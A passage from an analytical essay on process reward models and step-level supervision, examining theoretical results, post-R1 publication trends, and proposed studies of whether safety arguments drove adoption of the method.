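Suppose that at each of 20 steps the new model always picks an option that the old one picked half the time. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, C is 2. But a language model's situation includes all the text so far, so different earlier choices always lead to different situations. C then becomes the ratio between the two models' probabilities of writing the whole solution, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia's team acknowledge that this happens for models that write one token at a time. They left to future work the case in which a model collects new data as it learns, which is how DeepSeek trained R1. So the theorem does not explain R1's success.

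The theorem also covers only total reward. If a learner raised every first-step score by 0.1 and lowered every second-step score by 0.1, the totals would be unchanged but every individual score would be wrong. The theorem's totals are sums of true step rewards, so a garbled step would lower them, whereas a mathematics answer key gives full marks to the face-mask solution despite its "2 days in a day". The theorem therefore addresses whether outcome labels can produce equally good performance, but leaves open whether they can expose errors in the trace.

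The paper's other main result concerns Math-Shepherd-style labels, which score a step by the chance that a model will finish correctly from there. Jia's team proved that using these chances directly as rewards can lead training to the wrong solution, while rewarding the change in the chance at each step cannot. Suppose solution A has an 80% chance of success after both its first and second steps, while solution B has a 50% chance after its first step and 100% after its second. Adding the chances gives 1.6 for A and 1.5 for B, so training would favour A, the worse solution. If the chance was 40% before the first step, the changes add up to 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so training would favour B.

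This supports the team's suggestion that any gap between the two kinds of supervision comes from the algorithms people used. If so, step-level supervision's advantage in 2023 was partly due to the algorithms available then, and a spread driven by benchmark gains would have ended once better algorithms closed the gap.

### Did the work stop after January 2025?

Measuring the trend properly would require quarterly counts from a citation index, divided by the total number of papers on reasoning in language models. The survey by Zheng and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Its bibliography is alphabetical, and 27 titles up to the first author Lin contain "process" or "PRM". The table shows the 24 whose preprints have a known month.

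| Period | Papers | Of these, on images, agents, tools or medicine |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| October to December 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| January to March 2025 | 5 | 2 |
| April to June 2025 | 10 | 5 |
| July to September 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 |

The work continued and peaked in the quarter after the R1 report, but many of those projects probably began before January 2025, because a paper takes months to produce. The fall in the following quarter could be the start of a decline, or the survey may have missed recent papers because it first appeared in October 2025, which left less time to find them. The survey also describes its coverage as selective. With numbers this small, the table can rule out a collapse in early 2025 but supports few other conclusions.

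The count also includes papers that question the need for PRMs. Feng's paper is in the count because its title contains "PRM", and Zheng's team classify the paper's self-judging method as a kind of PRM. In a raw count, it would look like evidence that PRMs are doing well.

Eleven of the 21 papers from 2025 are on images, agents, tools or medicine, compared with none of the three from 2024. Final answers in these areas are often harder to check or take many actions to reach. This shift fits the explanation that PRMs became unnecessary mainly where a program can check the answer.

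The stated reasons changed less. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, still presented step-level rewards as an advance on "simplistic outcome-based score annotations". In May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues returned to PRMs as a fallback for problems on which every attempt fails. Their 7-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 79.2% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder training set than MATH, and a full pass of ordinary training reduced this only to 77.5%. That is a strong technical reason to want step scores, but in their own data the PRM's scores matched correctness much less well on the harder problems, where the fallback is needed most.

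Also in May 2026, *The Deterministic Horizon* treated step labels as an investment decision and examined how much they help for a fixed number of training examples. Its running example is a compliance assistant whose answers take 12 steps of legal reasoning, but even there the learner's goal is to recognise whether a chain reaches the right answer. In August, *Thinking Costs Tokens* cited the 2023 result that process supervision "significantly outperforms outcome supervision" to support a program that checks the arithmetic and sources behind answers to financial questions.

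A keyword search would probably count *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (September 2026) as safety-motivated, but "safety" in its title refers to the safety of a scene. The paper emphasizes transparency and error correction when it describes process supervision, and it cites the founding work for its gains in mathematical reasoning. Under the six codes used earlier, this passage belongs under accuracy and interpretability.

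In the passages discussed here, none of these 2025 and 2026 papers gives oversight of dangerous systems as its reason. A boom in PRM research would not by itself prove a safety motive, because researchers have other reasons to use PRMs. Hard problems still produce too little reward, many tasks have no answer key, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench give researchers a new score to improve. Groups that have already built PRM tools and datasets also have a reason to keep using them.

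A decline would be equally ambiguous, because some researchers may have cut back on step-level rewards for safety reasons after accepting the warning by Korbak's team about training on written reasoning. Stronger evidence of a safety motive would be a group that keeps human step labels when cheaper labels lead to equal benchmark scores, or that accepts a lower score in exchange for fewer errors in the reasoning traces.

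### Comparing the founding papers with similar methods

One study that could separate the answers would compare many method papers on reasoning, some with a safety argument and some without. For each, a coder would record the number of later papers that used or extended the method within two years, leaving out those that only mentioned it. A regression could then estimate

log(1 + uptake) = a + b × safety argument + controls

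where b is the difference associated with the safety argument. The controls have to cover the other things that came with the founding papers.

| Confounder | How it could look like an effect of the safety argument | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lab prestige | Researchers follow DeepMind and OpenAI closely, whatever they argue | Other papers from the same labs, such as Cobbe and colleagues' |
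| The released dataset | PRM800K made the method cheap to try | Papers that released similar data with no safety argument |
| The headline score | Readers saw 78.2% against 72.4% | Papers with gains of similar size |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | It raised interest in every method for reasoning | Uptake before September 2024 only |

The 2021 verifier paper is the most useful comparison because it shares the company, three authors, a free dataset and a large gain in accuracy with the 2023 paper. But its dataset, GSM8K, became a standard test, so most of its citations are probably for the problems and not the verifier. The 2023 paper is also cited for its test set. DeepSeek's team, for example, rejected PRMs but still reported R1's score on MATH-500, which they credit to Lightman's team.

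The release of o1 is the hardest confounder to remove. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, and its best-known published work on reasoning was the 2023 paper, so anyone trying to reproduce o1 had a reason to try PRMs. Models released after o1 might also have learned from its outputs, so DeepSeek's researchers repeated an experiment on a model from August 2024 to rule this out. A study of how step-level supervision spread could also stop at August 2024, but that would leave only fifteen months of data after the 2023 paper.

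The larger difficulty is that few papers on reasoning make a safety argument. Suppose a study compared 30 papers that make one with 300 that don't, and that log uptake had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is a guess. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the safety argument nearly doubled uptake.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses the reasons researchers recorded at each stage to map how their projects developed, including failed attempts. One of its cases is R1, including why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs. Mapping a sample of PRM papers this way would show when each group turned to step labels and what problem it was trying to solve. It would miss any reasons a group did not write down, and few teams publish their failures as DeepSeek did.

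### Randomising the description

An experiment could avoid most of these confounders. Researchers who train reasoning models would read a one-page description of the same method and say whether they would try it. The descriptions would vary randomly in four ways: whether they include a safety argument, whether they name a famous lab, whether they offer a free dataset, and how large an accuracy gain they report. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in willingness to try the method between researchers who saw the safety argument and those who didn't would be an effect of the argument.

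The page without the safety argument should contain a paragraph of the same length on another topic, such as computing cost, because otherwise the study would partly measure the effect of a longer description. The invitation should not mention safety.

If 30% of researchers would try the method without the safety argument and 40% would try it with the argument, the study would need about 710 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Varying four things takes no more people than varying one, because every reply counts towards all four comparisons. At the 18% reply rate of the *MUSES* survey, getting 710 replies would take about 3,900 invitations. Asking each person about several methods would reduce that number.

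Researchers in 2026 already know about PRMs and R1, so their responses to a description of the 2023 paper would mostly reflect what they remember. The study would have to describe an unfamiliar method, and its result would apply more to safety arguments in general than to the one made in May 2023. It is also easier to say one would try a method than to try it, so the choice would be more realistic if participants had a limited amount of free computing time to spend on one of several described methods.

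The accuracy setting could also include a version where the method scores two points lower than its rival. The 2023 paper could not show whether anyone would accept a loss in accuracy for safer reasoning, because its method did better on both. Comparing how many people choose the lower-scoring method with and without the safety argument would directly measure how large an alignment tax they would accept.
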